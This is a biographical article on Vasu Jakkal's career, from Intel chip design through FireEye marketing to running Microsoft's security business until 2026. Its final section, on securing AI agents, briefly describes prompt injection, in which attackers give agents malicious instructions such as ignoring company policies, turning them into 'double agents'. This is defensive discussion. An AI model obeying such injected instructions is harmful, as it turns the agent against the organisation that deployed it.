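# Vasu Jakkal: career from FireEye marketing chief to head of Microsoft's security business

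## Education and career before Microsoft, to 2020

Vasumati P. Jakkal, known as Vasu, is an Indian-born electrical engineer who moved from processor design into technology marketing and later ran Microsoft's security business for six years. From 2017 to 2020 she was chief marketing officer (CMO) of the security company FireEye. At Microsoft she was one of many corporate vice presidents (CVPs), a senior rank below executive vice president. On 30 June 2026 she announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving Microsoft but did not name her next job, according to *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal Reveals Security Leadership Role Departure* in CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers.

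Jakkal has worked on the commercial side of the security industry. Her published biographies list no post as a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who protects an organisation's own systems.

### Education

Jakkal was born in Pune, in western India. In 2023 she told the Australian Institute of Company Directors that a woman pursuing science was practically unheard of there, and that she was the first woman in her family to work outside the home. She studied electrical engineering, won a scholarship to study in the United States, and earned a master's in the subject at the University of Minnesota.

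Sources disagree about where Jakkal took her first degree. Aptiv, the industrial technology company whose board she joined in 2024, lists the College of Engineering, Pune, in its *Notice of Annual General Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The National Press Foundation, for which she briefed journalists in 2021, lists the same college, as did FireEye in its 2017 statement announcing her appointment, which Digital Terminal printed at length. The American Bazaar (2026) uses the college's present name, COEP Technological University, Pune. Zonebourse's *Vasu Jakkal*, an entry in a financial database, instead lists the College of Engineering & Technology in Akola, another city in the same state.

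The evidence for Pune is much stronger than for Akola. Aptiv had good reason to get Jakkal's biography right in its proxy statement, because shareholders rely on that document when they vote on directors. Her own LinkedIn profile also lists COEP, and Stackforce's *Vasu Jakkal* is a machine-made copy of that profile. These accounts are probably not independent, since most likely come from Jakkal or her employers' press offices. But she is a good authority on where she studied, and Zonebourse gives no date, subject or source for Akola. A change of colleges partway through her studies could explain both records, though none of the biographies mentions one.

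The profile gives 1997 for the bachelor's degree and 1999 for the master's, which fits the start of her first job in August 1999. It also lists the Stanford Graduate School of Business for 2011. This was an executive education programme in strategic marketing management, not a degree. By then she was running product marketing for part of Intel.

Jakkal has described her years as an engineering student in the 1990s as isolating. "Often, I was the only woman in the room," she told AICD, adding that she had no role models and felt she had no voice. She said she realised at some point that she had to speak up and be bold.

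### Intel, LSI and Brocade

Jakkal worked at the processor maker Intel from 1999 to 2012. Official biographies summarize those years in one line as work in engineering, marketing, strategy and general management. The only dated breakdown is in her LinkedIn profile, so the details that follow are her own account.

Jakkal began as a design engineer on the Pentium 4, one of Intel's main processors at the time, and became an engineering manager. Her responsibilities included the chip's branch prediction unit and its front-side bus. When the next instruction in a program depends on a result the processor has not yet worked out, the branch prediction unit predicts which way the program will go so that the chip can keep working. The front-side bus carries data between the processor and the rest of the computer. She also managed a team working on the chip's internal design.

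In 2005 she moved into planning, as a senior strategic planner in Intel's Ultra Mobility Group. She worked on the roadmap for the company's lowest-power processors and on its go-to-market strategy (target customers, packaging, price, sales channels and message). From 2007 to 2010 she was chief of staff to the general manager of a new group of more than 1,200 people. The group developed systems on a chip, which combine a processor with other components on one piece of silicon, and was trying to take Intel into markets beyond the PC where the British company ARM's designs were already established. Her last Intel job, from March 2010 to April 2012, was head of product marketing and product management for Atom, a family of low-power processors, in the embedded and communications group. While at Intel she founded the Women at Intel network.

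Jakkal took about a decade to move from working on circuits to working in sales, with jobs in planning and as a chief of staff in between. By the time she left Intel, she had spent nearly six years in engineering and about two in a job with "marketing" in its title.

In April 2012 she joined LSI, which designed chips and software for data storage and networking. She was chief of staff and technical adviser to the chief executive and the chief operating officer, and head of strategic initiatives and marketing. When LSI created the post of chief operating officer, it appointed Jeff Richardson, who reported to the chief executive, Abhi Talwalkar (LSI, 2011). A chief of staff in such a company manages the executive's agenda and follows up on decisions, usually without running a large department. According to her profile, Jakkal also worked on executive communications and growth initiatives.

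Jakkal's time at LSI ended in May 2014. Avago Technologies bought the company that month, according to Lattice Semiconductor's *Jeff Richardson*. Her profile gives the buyer as Broadcom, the name Avago took after later buying that company. She also writes that she co-led LSI's integration into Avago, but her own account is the only source for this.

In June 2014 Jakkal joined Brocade, which made networking equipment, particularly the switches that connect servers to storage in data centres. She was vice president of corporate marketing and strategy. SecurityBrief Asia's *FireEye's new marketing chief says the company has a 'compelling' story* (2017) lists her core duties as global brand, corporate communications, marketing strategy and operations, and "thought leadership", meaning publishing ideas that make a company look expert. She reported to the chief marketing officer, a post Brocade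 had given to Christine Heckart shortly before Jakkal arrived.

Brocade was then a hardware company trying to earn more from software. Jakkal's profile lists very large growth figures under this job for the share price, software revenue and revenue influenced by marketing. These figures cover the whole company or its whole marketing team, and no outside source links them to her work. She left in August 2017, after Brocade had agreed to a takeover by Broadcom but before the deal closed.

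### FireEye before her arrival

FireEye became known for sandboxing, which means opening suspicious files in an isolated imitation of an ordinary computer and monitoring what they do. The company sold a dedicated machine that did this on the customer's premises. If a document tried to install hidden software or contact an unknown server, the machine could flag it before it damaged a real computer. Sandboxing could catch attacks that nobody had seen before, whereas traditional antivirus software compared files with a list of known threats.

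FireEye lost this advantage when makers of firewalls, which filter traffic entering a network, added sandboxing to their own products, according to Forrester's *Revenge Of The SaaS*. Customers then had less reason to buy a separate machine. Jane Wright, an analyst at Technology Business Research, said in CRN's *One Year Of Kevin Mandia* (2017) that FireEye had been the fastest-growing security vendor in her firm's benchmark in 2014 but was near the bottom three years later.

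FireEye had also fallen out with its channel, the independent resellers and service firms that sold its products. In December 2013 it bought Mandiant, a firm that investigates security breaches, and so began competing with resellers that offered their own security services. These resellers also complained that FireEye drew no clear line between its direct sales and theirs. One of them recalled in CRN's *FireEye Execs Admit Channel Troubles And Pledge To Win Back Partner Trust* that resellers at a meeting of FireEye's partner council had discussed whether the company was finished and concluded "not yet".

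Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, became FireEye's chief executive in June 2016, after the share price had fallen by 60 per cent in a year. He wanted to shift the company from on-premises appliances to a broader, cloud-based security business. The centrepiece was Helix, a platform that combined FireEye's tools, including those for networks and endpoints (devices such as laptops and servers), in a single console and went on sale on 31 March 2017, according to CRN's *FireEye Execs Say Channel Turnaround Strategy Is Starting To Take Hold*. In November 2016, Mandia hired a new head of sales, Bill Robbins, who set rules on which deals belonged to resellers and which to FireEye, and introduced new pricing.

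All of this was under way before Jakkal joined, but marketing had lagged behind. Randle Moore, the president of a Houston reseller, praised Mandia in June 2017 but told CRN that FireEye still suffered from confusing messaging and too many products. Another partner, who asked not to be named, remembered the "splash" the company had once made and said it had since gone quiet.

### Appointment and aims

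Jakkal replaced Kara Wilson, who had led FireEye's marketing since September 2013 and left in July 2017 to become CMO of Rubrik, a data-management company. According to CRN's *FireEye Chief Marketing Officer Departs For New Role Outside Security Industry*, Vitor DeSouza, vice president of global communications, filled in for the summer. FireEye announced Jakkal's appointment in September. It was her first post as CMO, and she reported to Mandia.

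She described her priorities in an interview for CRN's *FireEye Names Former Brocade Marketing VP As New CMO*. She wanted to simplify and unify FireEye's messaging and give the company a distinct brand that would stand out from the noise of security marketing. Resellers were a large part of her plan. She said of the channel, "We have to figure that out," and spoke of repairing relations with resellers and helping them market new products, starting with an upcoming release of FireEye's endpoint software.

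Jakkal described marketers as "business drivers first and marketers second" and argued that she was suited to FireEye because she had done something similar before. She said its move from appliances to a platform was "very similar" to Brocade's move from hardware to software, and she had also worked through a reorganisation at LSI. The comparison is partly fair, since all three companies were trying to stop depending on an ageing hardware business. It is less clear how much her time at Brocade prepared her for FireEye's trouble with the channel, which came from a particular dispute over Mandiant's services.

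An unnamed FireEye partner told CRN that the company's messaging and marketing were a key area to fix, and that a "fresh set of eyes" with experience of such changes could help. CRN had printed almost the same remark from an unnamed partner when Wilson left, so both remarks may come from the same person. Some months earlier, Moore had complained under his own name about confusing messaging, which is stronger evidence that resellers saw a real problem.

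According to her profile, her department covered the global brand, internal and external communications, product marketing, regional marketing teams, events, digital work and sales lead generation.

### What changed by 2020

In early 2018 CRN's *FireEye CEO* reported that Mandia had asked Jakkal to simplify the company's messaging and tell its story to customers and resellers. Until then FireEye had sold its products under two-letter codes: NX for network security, EX for email, HX for endpoints, PX for network forensics and IX for integration. The new messaging presented three products with plain names, for email, endpoint and network security, and Helix as the hub that connected them.

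About five months after Jakkal started, Mandia, the chief executive, told analysts and investors that the work on pricing, packaging and positioning was "already getting results". He also attributed better relations with resellers to other factors, including a new version of the endpoint software, which he called the most channel-ready product FireEye had released. In 2017, when Jakkal was at the company for less than four months, revenue rose 5.2 per cent to $751.1 million and the net loss narrowed from $480.1 million to $303.7 million.

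By June 2018 FireEye was calling itself an "intelligence-led security company", a phrase that Phil Montgomery, a vice president of product marketing, explained in Black Hat's *Interviews* (2018), published for its security conference. The company was still using the phrase in 2020. No source identifies who coined it, but keeping a company's description of itself consistent is a large part of a CMO's job.

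Jakkal's interviews show what the phrase was supposed to mean. She told Hart, in *American History in Binary Code*, that technology alone could not stop attackers. Analysts also had to work directly on real attacks and keep using what they learned to improve the tools, in what she called a "tight innovation loop". This was a good sales argument because few rivals had a comparable force of investigators. It made Mandiant, the source of the quarrel with resellers, the reason to buy FireEye's products. In the same interview she warned of criminals altering genuine data, such as bank statements and health records, a threat she thought the public had hardly considered.

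She took a similar view of marketing in general. The notes to *Album 2 Track 8*, a Brands, Beats & Bytes podcast episode from her FireEye years, summarise her approach as winning "hearts and minds", because people decide with their emotions and then use data to justify the decision. In this view, companies that sell to other businesses should tell stories instead of listing features. The hosts trace her own story back to *Star Trek*, which she watched in India at the age of nine. She also discussed storytelling on the *Marketing InSecurity Podcast* (Rutsky, 2019), a show for security marketers, where the host noted that she put the hashtag #changetheworld on nearly all her social media posts.

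She also took this message outside the trade press, in a 2018 video interview with NBC Bay Area, a local television station. The station asked about her personal journey, how she got into marketing, what makes an effective leader and her declared mission for FireEye. It introduced her as a "purpose-driven" marketing and business leader whose childhood in India had shaped how she handled personal and professional challenges.

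Jakkal appears to have reorganised FireEye's marketing department. *Ignite USA 2020 Keynote session*, from B2B Marketing's conference programme, advertised a talk by her on how FireEye had merged separate marketing teams into one and was combining creative work with marketing software. The talk's title referred to a journey "from challenger to leader", but its description still called FireEye a challenger brand in a crowded field. Conference billing is promotional and usually comes from the speaker's office, so it is poor evidence that the merger worked. It is reasonable evidence that the merger took place, since FireEye's staff could easily have contradicted it.

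The company's results for 2019, her last full year there, were mixed. FireEye (2020) reported record revenue of $889 million, up 7 per cent from 2018. Billings, roughly what a company invoices in a period, also set a record at $926 million but fell short of FireEye's forecast of $937 million to $947 million. The company's operating loss widened slightly, from 22 to 24 per cent of revenue.

Within those totals the business was changing in the direction Mandia had wanted:

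- Platform products, cloud subscriptions, managed services and Mandiant's consulting made up 59 per cent of billings in the last quarter of 2019, and had grown by 23 per cent in a year.
- Annual recurring revenue from the platform, cloud and managed services reached $280 million, a rise of 31 per cent.

Clearer messaging may have helped sell the newer products, as may the products themselves, Robbins's work on sales and pricing, and demand for Mandiant's investigators. The effects of these causes cannot be separated using the figures. FireEye's announcement of the results does not mention Jakkal. Her profile lists several marketing awards from the period, which are evidence of her standing among marketers but not of sales.

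Helix did not win the position FireEye had hoped for. Forrester later judged that the platform never took over the market for security analytics and that FireEye's products failed to become dominant, while Mandiant rebuilt itself around services and software subscriptions. The company sold the FireEye name and product line in 2021 and kept Mandiant, which Google bought the following year. Biographies that describe Jakkal's former employer as "acquired by Google" are therefore right about the company, but the brand she had promoted for nearly three years already belonged to a different owner. She left in June 2020 and joined Microsoft that July.

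## Running Microsoft's security business, 2020 to 2026

Jakkal ran the commercial side of Microsoft's security business, which covered strategy, packaging and marketing. Other executives led most of the engineers who built the products and the staff who defended Microsoft's own systems. Microsoft Security sells software that detects and blocks attacks, identity products that check who is signing in, and compliance products that help customers follow rules about the data they hold. It also sells tools for managing staff laptops and phones and for handling personal data.

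### Title and reporting line

Early sources give different titles for her. In January 2021, Neowin's *Microsoft shares stats about its security business* called her CVP of Security, Compliance and Identity. Two months later, Element, an industrial software company, announced that she was joining its board. Its press release, which appears in MarTech Series' *Element Announces the Appointment of Vasu Jakkal to its Board of Directors*, added "Marketing" to her title in the opening paragraph but left it out in the line after her quotation. An undated biography from Indiaspora, a network for people of Indian origin, calls her CMO of the same three areas.

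Jakkal seems to have both led marketing and run the business from early on, with different biographies emphasizing different jobs. There is little evidence that these titles mark a promotion from one job to the other. Element's press release already described her team as responsible for "business and marketing". In mid-2021, the host of Microsoft's *Investor Relations Fireside Chat Series* introduced her to investors as the person responsible for the security business. That September, the National Press Foundation still listed guiding "all aspects" of marketing among her main duties.

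By January 2023, Jakkal's title included "Management", according to CRN's *Microsoft Says 15,000 Partners Are Driving Its $20 Billion Security Business*. This may have been only a change of label, because her January 2021 post for Microsoft already counted device management in the security revenue. Privacy was a real addition. In mid-2021 she told investors that Microsoft was "looking at" privacy management. By January 2023 the company was selling a privacy product line called Priva, and in June AICD included privacy in her responsibilities. A biography for the 2026 edition of CYBERSEC, a security conference, described her as head of the whole business and named all five areas.

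It is less clear whom she reported to. Stackforce's copy of her LinkedIn profile calls her the "Directly Responsible Individual" to Microsoft's chief executive and senior leadership team. In technology companies this phrase usually means the person who answers for a piece of work, so it does not establish that she reported to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. A CVP would normally report to someone below him. Her farewell post does not settle the question either, because she thanked many executives in it, including Nadella and Judson Althoff, who ran Microsoft's commercial business.

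### What the job involved

Jakkal's strategy was to sell Microsoft's many security products as one system. In the 2021 conversation with investors, her colleague Harvinder Bhela said a typical large customer might use more than 50 security products from different vendors. Those products did not work together, and an attacker who got past one could move through the gaps between the others. Microsoft responded by connecting its own products so that they could share warnings.

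Jakkal tied this to "zero trust", an approach to security that checks the user's identity at every sign-in, gives users only the access they need for the task, and assumes that an attacker may already have got in. Older network security trusted anyone already inside the company network. She advised customers to begin with identity, which suited Microsoft commercially because many organisations already used its sign-in service, Azure Active Directory, for Office 365 and could extend it to other companies' applications.

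The system also had to cover machines and clouds that Microsoft did not make or run. In a January 2021 post, Jakkal listed versions of Microsoft's Defender software for Apple, Android and Linux devices, and tools for protecting work hosted by Amazon and Google. She had been at the company for about six months, so much of that engineering probably began before she arrived, although AICD's 2023 profile of her presented the wider coverage as a recent expansion.

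Her duties also include packaging, which means deciding which features go into which subscription. In 2021 the per-user Microsoft 365 E3 plan included antivirus software, sign-in tools and controls against data leaks. The higher E5 plan added advanced threat protection and compliance tools, and customers could also buy either group separately. Each feature reserved for the higher plan gives customers a reason to pay more. Jakkal's profile does not mention pricing, but it lists the go-to-market plan among her responsibilities, and such a plan normally includes price.

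She was also responsible for Microsoft's relations with industry analysts, whose rankings many companies consult when they choose software. According to Bhela, by mid-2021 the research firm Gartner had placed Microsoft among the leaders in five of its product comparisons, and Forrester had done so in six.

The job also included working with resellers and other partners, where Microsoft had to overcome a poor reputation in security. Russell Reeder, chief executive of the reseller Netrix, told CRN that "people called us crazy" for partnering with Microsoft on security in 2019. By January 2023 Microsoft counted more than 15,000 security partners. CRN noted that the company did not appear to have published a comparable figure a year earlier, so the growth is unknown.

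Jakkal worked with engineers on product plans and regularly briefed Microsoft's board. She told AICD that directors learn little from hearing that security spending has doubled unless they also hear what the money achieved. Her briefings therefore gave the return on each category of spending and translated technical risks into possible economic losses.

### Bell, Gallot and the CISO

"Security chief" is a misleading label for Jakkal. CRN has used it for Charlie Bell and his successor, Hayete Gallot, who both outranked her as executive vice presidents and reported to Nadella.

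In mid-2021, several corporate vice presidents shared responsibility for security at Microsoft. Jakkal ran the security business, Gallot led security sales, and Bhela led engineering for the security, compliance and management products in Microsoft 365. Microsoft then hired Bell from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, for a new post overseeing security, compliance, identity and management, according to Windows Central's *Former Amazon cloud exec will oversee new security division at Microsoft*. He started that September. A year later, The Information described him as Microsoft's most senior cybersecurity executive, with an organisation of 10,000 employees.

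Bell's post and Jakkal's title listed almost the same product areas, so the two roles are easy to confuse, but the work was different. Microsoft's *Charlie Bell* biography describes him as leading "a team of engineers". He also oversaw work to make Microsoft's own systems and products safer. Jakkal helped shape product plans, but her profile describes this as working closely with engineering, which is much less than running it.

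Gallot replaced Bell in February 2026, and Bell moved to a role focused on engineering quality. Gallot had spent more than 15 years at Microsoft before a short period at Google Cloud. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella told staff that the leaders across the security business would now report to Gallot. These leaders presumably included Jakkal, though he did not name her. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* summarised Gallot's responsibilities as product direction, execution and delivery.

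Gallot's background was closer to Jakkal's than Bell's had been. Nadella credited Gallot with a large part in designing Microsoft's "Security Solution Area", one of the groupings through which the company organises its sales, and CRN credits Jakkal with helping to build it. Five years before Gallot took over the division, she and Jakkal were both CVPs and answered investors' questions together.

Microsoft's CISO and a group of deputies were responsible for protecting the company itself. TechNadu's *Recent Cybersecurity Appointments Highlight Leadership Shifts Across Enterprise and Government* lists one of the deputies, Michael Srihari, as responsible for operations that protect Microsoft's "global environment". AICD reports that Jakkal's board briefings covered the risks facing Microsoft as well as its customers, but she was not responsible for the company's defences.

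### Revenue growth

Microsoft announced its annual security revenue three times during Jakkal's first three years. CRN gathered most of the figures below, and the rest come from Jakkal's posts for Microsoft. All the figures are rounded, and Microsoft gave most of them as minimums. Microsoft's Sentinel product collects security records from across a customer's systems so that analysts can search them for signs of an attack.

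| Announced | Revenue in previous 12 months | Security customers | Sentinel customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | $10 billion | 400,000 | 9,000 |
| January 2022 | $15 billion | 650,000 | 15,000 |
| January 2023 | $20 billion | 860,000 | 20,000 |

AICD wrote that revenue had doubled since before Jakkal joined, which is about right but may slightly understate the growth. The $10 billion covers calendar year 2020, and she arrived halfway through it. Revenue was then rising by more than 40 per cent a year, so the total for the 12 months before she arrived was probably lower.

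The same growth rate limits how much credit she can take. It implies revenue of roughly $7 billion in 2019, before she joined, and a new executive could have had little effect on sales in the second half of 2020. She inherited a business that was already growing very fast. Revenue then grew by about 50 per cent in 2021 and about 33 per cent in 2022.

Microsoft's security business had passed $20 billion by the end of 2022. Jakkal's profile still described a "$20B+" business in 2026, and CRN repeated the number when she left. The business may have been much larger by then, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

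The figure's exact scope is also unclear. Gallot told investors in 2021 that security revenue appeared in Microsoft's accounts under Office 365, Windows and Azure, its cloud computing service. Most of it came from per-user subscriptions. A customer who bought the E5 plan paid one price for email, office software and security, so Microsoft had to decide how much of that price to count as security. Gallot did not explain how it decided.

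Bundling is probably the strongest rival explanation for the growth. When the host asked whether security sold Microsoft 365 or Microsoft 365 sold security, Gallot replied, "Not sure, but it's driving security and compliance for sure." Security gave customers a reason to move to a higher plan, and those who had already moved had less reason to buy security from another vendor. Jakkal did not invent this approach. Holmes, in *The Architect of Microsoft’s Vaunted Cloud Bundle Turns His Gaze to AI*, credits the company's cloud bundle to Takeshi Numoto, a marketing executive who had been influential there for two decades.

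Jakkal told AICD that "the growth comes from our portfolio expansion" and that customers tended to start with one product and adopt more. Her January 2023 post for Microsoft gave some support for this. She reported that the number of organisations using four or more of Microsoft's types of security product had risen by over 40 per cent in a year, and that the company had released more than 300 security improvements in six months. She also promised customers savings of up to 60 per cent if they replaced other vendors' products with Microsoft's. Microsoft produced that estimate itself, using published or estimated prices for its rivals' products.

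Demand was rising too. Remote work had moved staff and their devices outside the office network. Jakkal told AICD that password attacks had increased from about 579 a second when she joined to 1,287 at the end of 2022. But rising demand does not fully explain the business's growth if Nadella was right that Microsoft was "taking share" in all its major security categories. Gately (2023), in *Microsoft Security Now $20 Billion Business with 'Tremendous Momentum'*, quoted an analyst's more cautious judgement that the company was a "serious contender" in parts of the market.

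Jakkal's most likely contribution was to persuade existing customers to use more of Microsoft's products. Packaging and a simple message are meant to do this, and the rise in customers using several products is consistent with it. But bundling would also produce that rise, because a customer who moves to a higher plan gets several products at once. No published figure separates the effect of persuasion from that of bundling, or her work from that of Gallot's sales staff and the engineers.

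### The 2023 breach and Microsoft's reply

The main criticism of Microsoft in these years concerned its own security. In June 2023 it emerged that attackers linked to China had broken into Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service, and reached accounts at several US government agencies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel appointed by the Department of Homeland Security, investigated the breach. In April 2024 it blamed "avoidable errors" by Microsoft, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*. It also judged the company's security culture inadequate.

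Signs of a problem with that culture had appeared before the breach. The Information reported in 2022, citing more than half a dozen current and former employees, that Bell had met resistance when he pressed his teams to be more vigilant about software flaws. Some long-serving managers thought he was setting too high a bar for stopping attacks on Microsoft's products. These accounts were anonymous, but they came well before the board's report and support the same conclusion.

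Microsoft responded with the Secure Future Initiative, a programme overseen by Bell to improve its internal security and the safety of its products. In November 2023, months before the board reported, the company announced major changes to how it developed software. Bell compared the effort to a 2002 memo in which Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, committed the company to focusing more on security. Microsoft later expanded the programme and made security part of employees' performance reviews, according to Briefly's *Microsoft hired a Google exec to replace security boss Charlie Bell*, a short summary of a Business Insider story.

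Joy Chik, Microsoft's president of identity and network access, told CRN in September 2024 that the initiative was strengthening the company's security and producing lessons for customers. Chik ran part of the business that the initiative was meant to fix, so her assessment is not independent. CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives* reported that the initiative remained a company priority in 2026.

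In CRN's account of the breach and the repairs, Bell and Chik speak for Microsoft and Jakkal does not appear. This fits the division of work, since the failures were in engineering and operations, but they were relevant to what she was selling. In January 2023 she had written that security was "built into everything we design, develop, and deliver", a claim the board's findings make hard to defend. The breach also exposed a weakness in her case for buying everything from one supplier, which is that a customer who gets email, identity and security from Microsoft depends heavily on how well Microsoft protects itself.

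She had publicly supported higher security standards for companies like Microsoft. In AICD's June 2023 profile, she welcomed the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, which proposed shifting responsibility for poor security from users to software vendors. She said it would "raise the security bar for technology providers".

### Departure

Jakkal announced her departure in a post on 30 June 2026, the last day of Microsoft's financial year. She wrote that the decision was her own and came from "a place of gratitude, joy, fullness and optimism for the future", but gave no more specific reason. She also called Microsoft Security "the #1 security business in the world".

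By then Gallot had been in charge for almost five months and was reorganising the division. The Information reported that she had moved more teams to AI security products, such as tools that find bugs in computer systems, while cutting some traditional products and merging engineering teams. She had also replaced several senior executives who had reported to Bell. NDTV's *Top Microsoft Executives Replaced In Major AI Overhaul* added that she had cut hundreds of jobs as part of wider layoffs at Microsoft. The company declined to comment on the report.

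Many senior people left the division in 2026. Chik announced her retirement in April, and Shawn Bice, another senior executive, joined Amazon Web Services in May. GeekWire listed further departures that summer:

- Rohan Kumar, a CVP in the security division, became president and chief platform officer of the software company Salesforce.
- Krishna Kumar Parthasarathy also went to Salesforce, as an executive vice president of engineering.
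- Rudra Mitra, who had led Microsoft's data-security business, joined Amazon Web Services.
- Rahul Prakash, a former head of product for Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff, moved to ServiceNow, another software company.

GeekWire also included Jakkal in its 30 July list, but wrote only that she had "stepped down after six years". NDTV did not name her among the executives who had left or whom Gallot had replaced. She left during the reorganisation and her exit may be related to it, but there is no published evidence that Gallot removed her. As of 30 July, Jakkal had not announced her next job.

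## Public speaking, views on AI, and board work

Jakkal often spoke for Microsoft Security at conferences, in interviews and on the company's blogs. Many of these appearances coincided with launches of products that her own team marketed. Her main subject moved from passwords in 2021 to artificial intelligence in 2023, and by 2025 to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

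### Passwords and "security for all"

In September 2021 Jakkal gave journalists a briefing titled "Cybersecurity Villains and Superheroes", according to the National Press Foundation. That month Microsoft began letting people remove the password from their Microsoft accounts and sign in with an authenticator app, a security key, Windows Hello or a code sent to their phone or email. VentureBeat later described Jakkal as leading the company's push for sign-in without passwords. She told the site that weak passwords were the entry point for most attacks.

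Her slogan had two halves. "Security is for all, and security requires all," she told AICD in 2023.

The first half meant that every organisation needed protection. Jakkal said attack tools had become so easy to get that criminals were targeting every industry, and no longer only large companies. She later said attacks could be even worse for small and medium-sized businesses, which lacked the staff to handle them. Her view of the threat is reasonable, but it also implies a larger market for Microsoft.

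In the second half, Jakkal argued that security teams were short of people and "desperately needed" women and recruits from more diverse backgrounds. She also believed that diverse teams were more creative and made better decisions. AICD wrote that a number of studies supported the claim about better decisions, but did not name any. Wider recruitment would help fill vacancies even if diverse teams performed no better than others.

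### What the attack figures measured

Jakkal told AICD that password attacks had risen from 579 to 1,287 a second, and that attackers needed an average of 72 minutes to reach critical data after someone clicked a phishing link.

The password figures came from Microsoft's monitoring of its own systems, and they count attempts, not successful break-ins. In a January 2023 post on identity security, Microsoft (2023) described three common methods:

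- **Password spray:** guessing common passwords against many accounts.
- **Phishing:** persuading people to type their password into a fake website or send it in reply to a message.
- **Breach replay:** taking passwords stolen from one site and trying them on others, since many people reuse them.

These attacks cost almost nothing to run on a huge scale, so the same criminals can raise the count by automating more guesses. The count can also rise because Microsoft has more accounts to protect or detects more attempts. It is good evidence that password-protected accounts are under constant attack, but a poor measure of the harm done. The same post reported that more than 99.9 per cent of compromised accounts lacked multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity.

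Jakkal's dates are also uncertain. She linked the figure of 579 to her arrival in 2020, but it appeared in Microsoft's *The passwordless future is here* (September 2021). She told VentureBeat that the number had reached 921 within a year. Joy Chik gave 1,287 in a January post for Microsoft (2023), and the company later said that figure covered 2022. The increase may have happened faster than Jakkal's account implied.

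The count kept climbing. Microsoft's *Pushing passkeys forward* (2025) put it at 7,000 a second in 2024, more than double the 2023 rate.

The 72-minute figure is harder to assess because AICD printed it without a source. Such an average can only include attacks in which the intruder reached the data, so it does not mean that every click leads to a loss. If the figure is roughly right, a security team that takes several hours to read an alert will often be too late.

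### AI for overstretched defenders

Jakkal's case for AI rested on the same problem of speed and volume. On 28 March 2023 she introduced Security Copilot at the first Microsoft Secure event. In her launch post for Microsoft (2023) she wrote that the odds were against defenders, who had to find threats hidden among huge numbers of harmless events, and that an estimated 3.4 million security jobs were unfilled worldwide.

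Security Copilot combined OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with a model Microsoft had built for security work. An analyst typed a question in ordinary language, and the security model selected suitable searches and procedures using Microsoft's information about current threats. The system then returned an explanation or suggested next steps. It could also summarise an incident for managers or help a new analyst learn the job.

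Jakkal promised that defenders could respond "within minutes instead of hours or days", but the post contained no trial results to support this. She acknowledged that the assistant "doesn't always get everything right" and said users could report errors. She also promised that Microsoft would not use customers' data to train the underlying AI models.

Practical 365's *Security Copilot*, a commentary on the launch, found the case for this assistant more obvious than the case for Microsoft's AI tools for office work, because security analysts had so many signals to interpret. This supports Jakkal's account of the need for the assistant, but not her claims about its performance. Microsoft did not make the product available worldwide until April 2024. That November, she gave an 11-minute online talk on security and generative AI at Ignite, one of the company's annual conferences.

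In March 2025 she announced 11 agents for Security Copilot, six from Microsoft and five from partner companies. In her post for Microsoft (2025), she argued that attacks had "surpassed human capacity". One agent sorted reports of phishing emails into real threats and false alarms, and explained each decision. Another looked for new users and applications that a company's access rules did not cover, then suggested a fix that staff could apply with one click. A third found software flaws and sped up Windows updates, with an administrator's approval.

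Jakkal described the agents as "another pair of eyes and pair of hands" in TechRadar's *Another pair of eyes*. Microsoft had detected more than 30 billion phishing emails in 2024, and she said people could not sort through that volume. This is a strong argument for automating routine checks, but it does not show how often the agents were right. Dismissing a real attack as a false alarm could be harmful.

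By then, her answer to the staff shortage was to recruit more widely and automate more of the work. Her later posts put much more weight on automation. In November 2025 she cited more than four million open security jobs and wrote that "human-scale defense alone" could not protect the digital world.

### Identities and limits for AI agents

From late 2025 Jakkal spoke as much about protecting companies from their own AI agents as about using agents for defence. She opened Microsoft's Security Forum at Ignite that November and shared another session with Charlie Bell. Her Microsoft post for the conference, *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025), called for security that was part of every layer of a company's technology and could act without waiting for a person.

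The post also introduced Agent 365, a product for managing agents. Its registry lists an organisation's agents and lets administrators quarantine any they have not approved. Other controls limit which data and systems each agent can reach, and block agents that an attacker may have taken over.

Jakkal returned to the subject in March 2026, in an opening keynote at the RSAC Conference, a large security industry event in San Francisco. "We cannot protect what we cannot see," she said, according to ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026). She wanted security, IT and development teams to share one view of what their AI agents were doing.

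She also said Microsoft had seen attackers use AI to write better phishing messages and debug their malware. North Korean groups had used it to invent identities and keep long-term access to organisations at very low cost. Jakkal argued that attackers look for connections between accounts and machines, while many companies still defend each one separately. She proposed using AI agents to continuously find and fix these connections before an attacker could use them.

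ITPro reported that keeping humans in the loop would be crucial to building trust in such systems. But Jakkal also listed "human-reliant response" among the weaknesses of older defences, and the report gives no rule for which fixes an agent could make alone. Some of the 2025 agents waited for staff to approve changes. A system that repairs itself continuously would lose much of its speed unless it skipped at least some of those approvals.

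She explained her position most fully in CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026), an interview published in June. Companies should protect agents much as they protect employees, she said, in three steps:

1. Give each agent its own identity, so that the company knows which agent is acting.
2. Check and audit what the agent has permission to do.
3. Set rules that grant access according to the agent's role and current circumstances, and do not leave that access open forever.

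Jakkal used shared agents to show why this matters. If one employee shares an agent with a colleague, the colleague may gain access to files that only the first employee should see. The problem becomes more complicated when agents create other agents.

She also warned about "double agents", AI agents that attackers have turned against their owners. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions, such as to ignore company policies. In a Cyber Magazine (2026) feature published in August, after she had left Microsoft, she again said that companies should treat agents like humans and limit their privileges.

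The comparison between AI agents and employees works well for access, because companies already know how to give new staff an account, restrict it and close it. It works less well for prompt injection, because an agent with a valid identity and the right permissions can still follow an attacker's instructions. Limiting permissions reduces the damage but does not stop the manipulation, and Jakkal told Cyber Magazine that agents needed separate protection against it.

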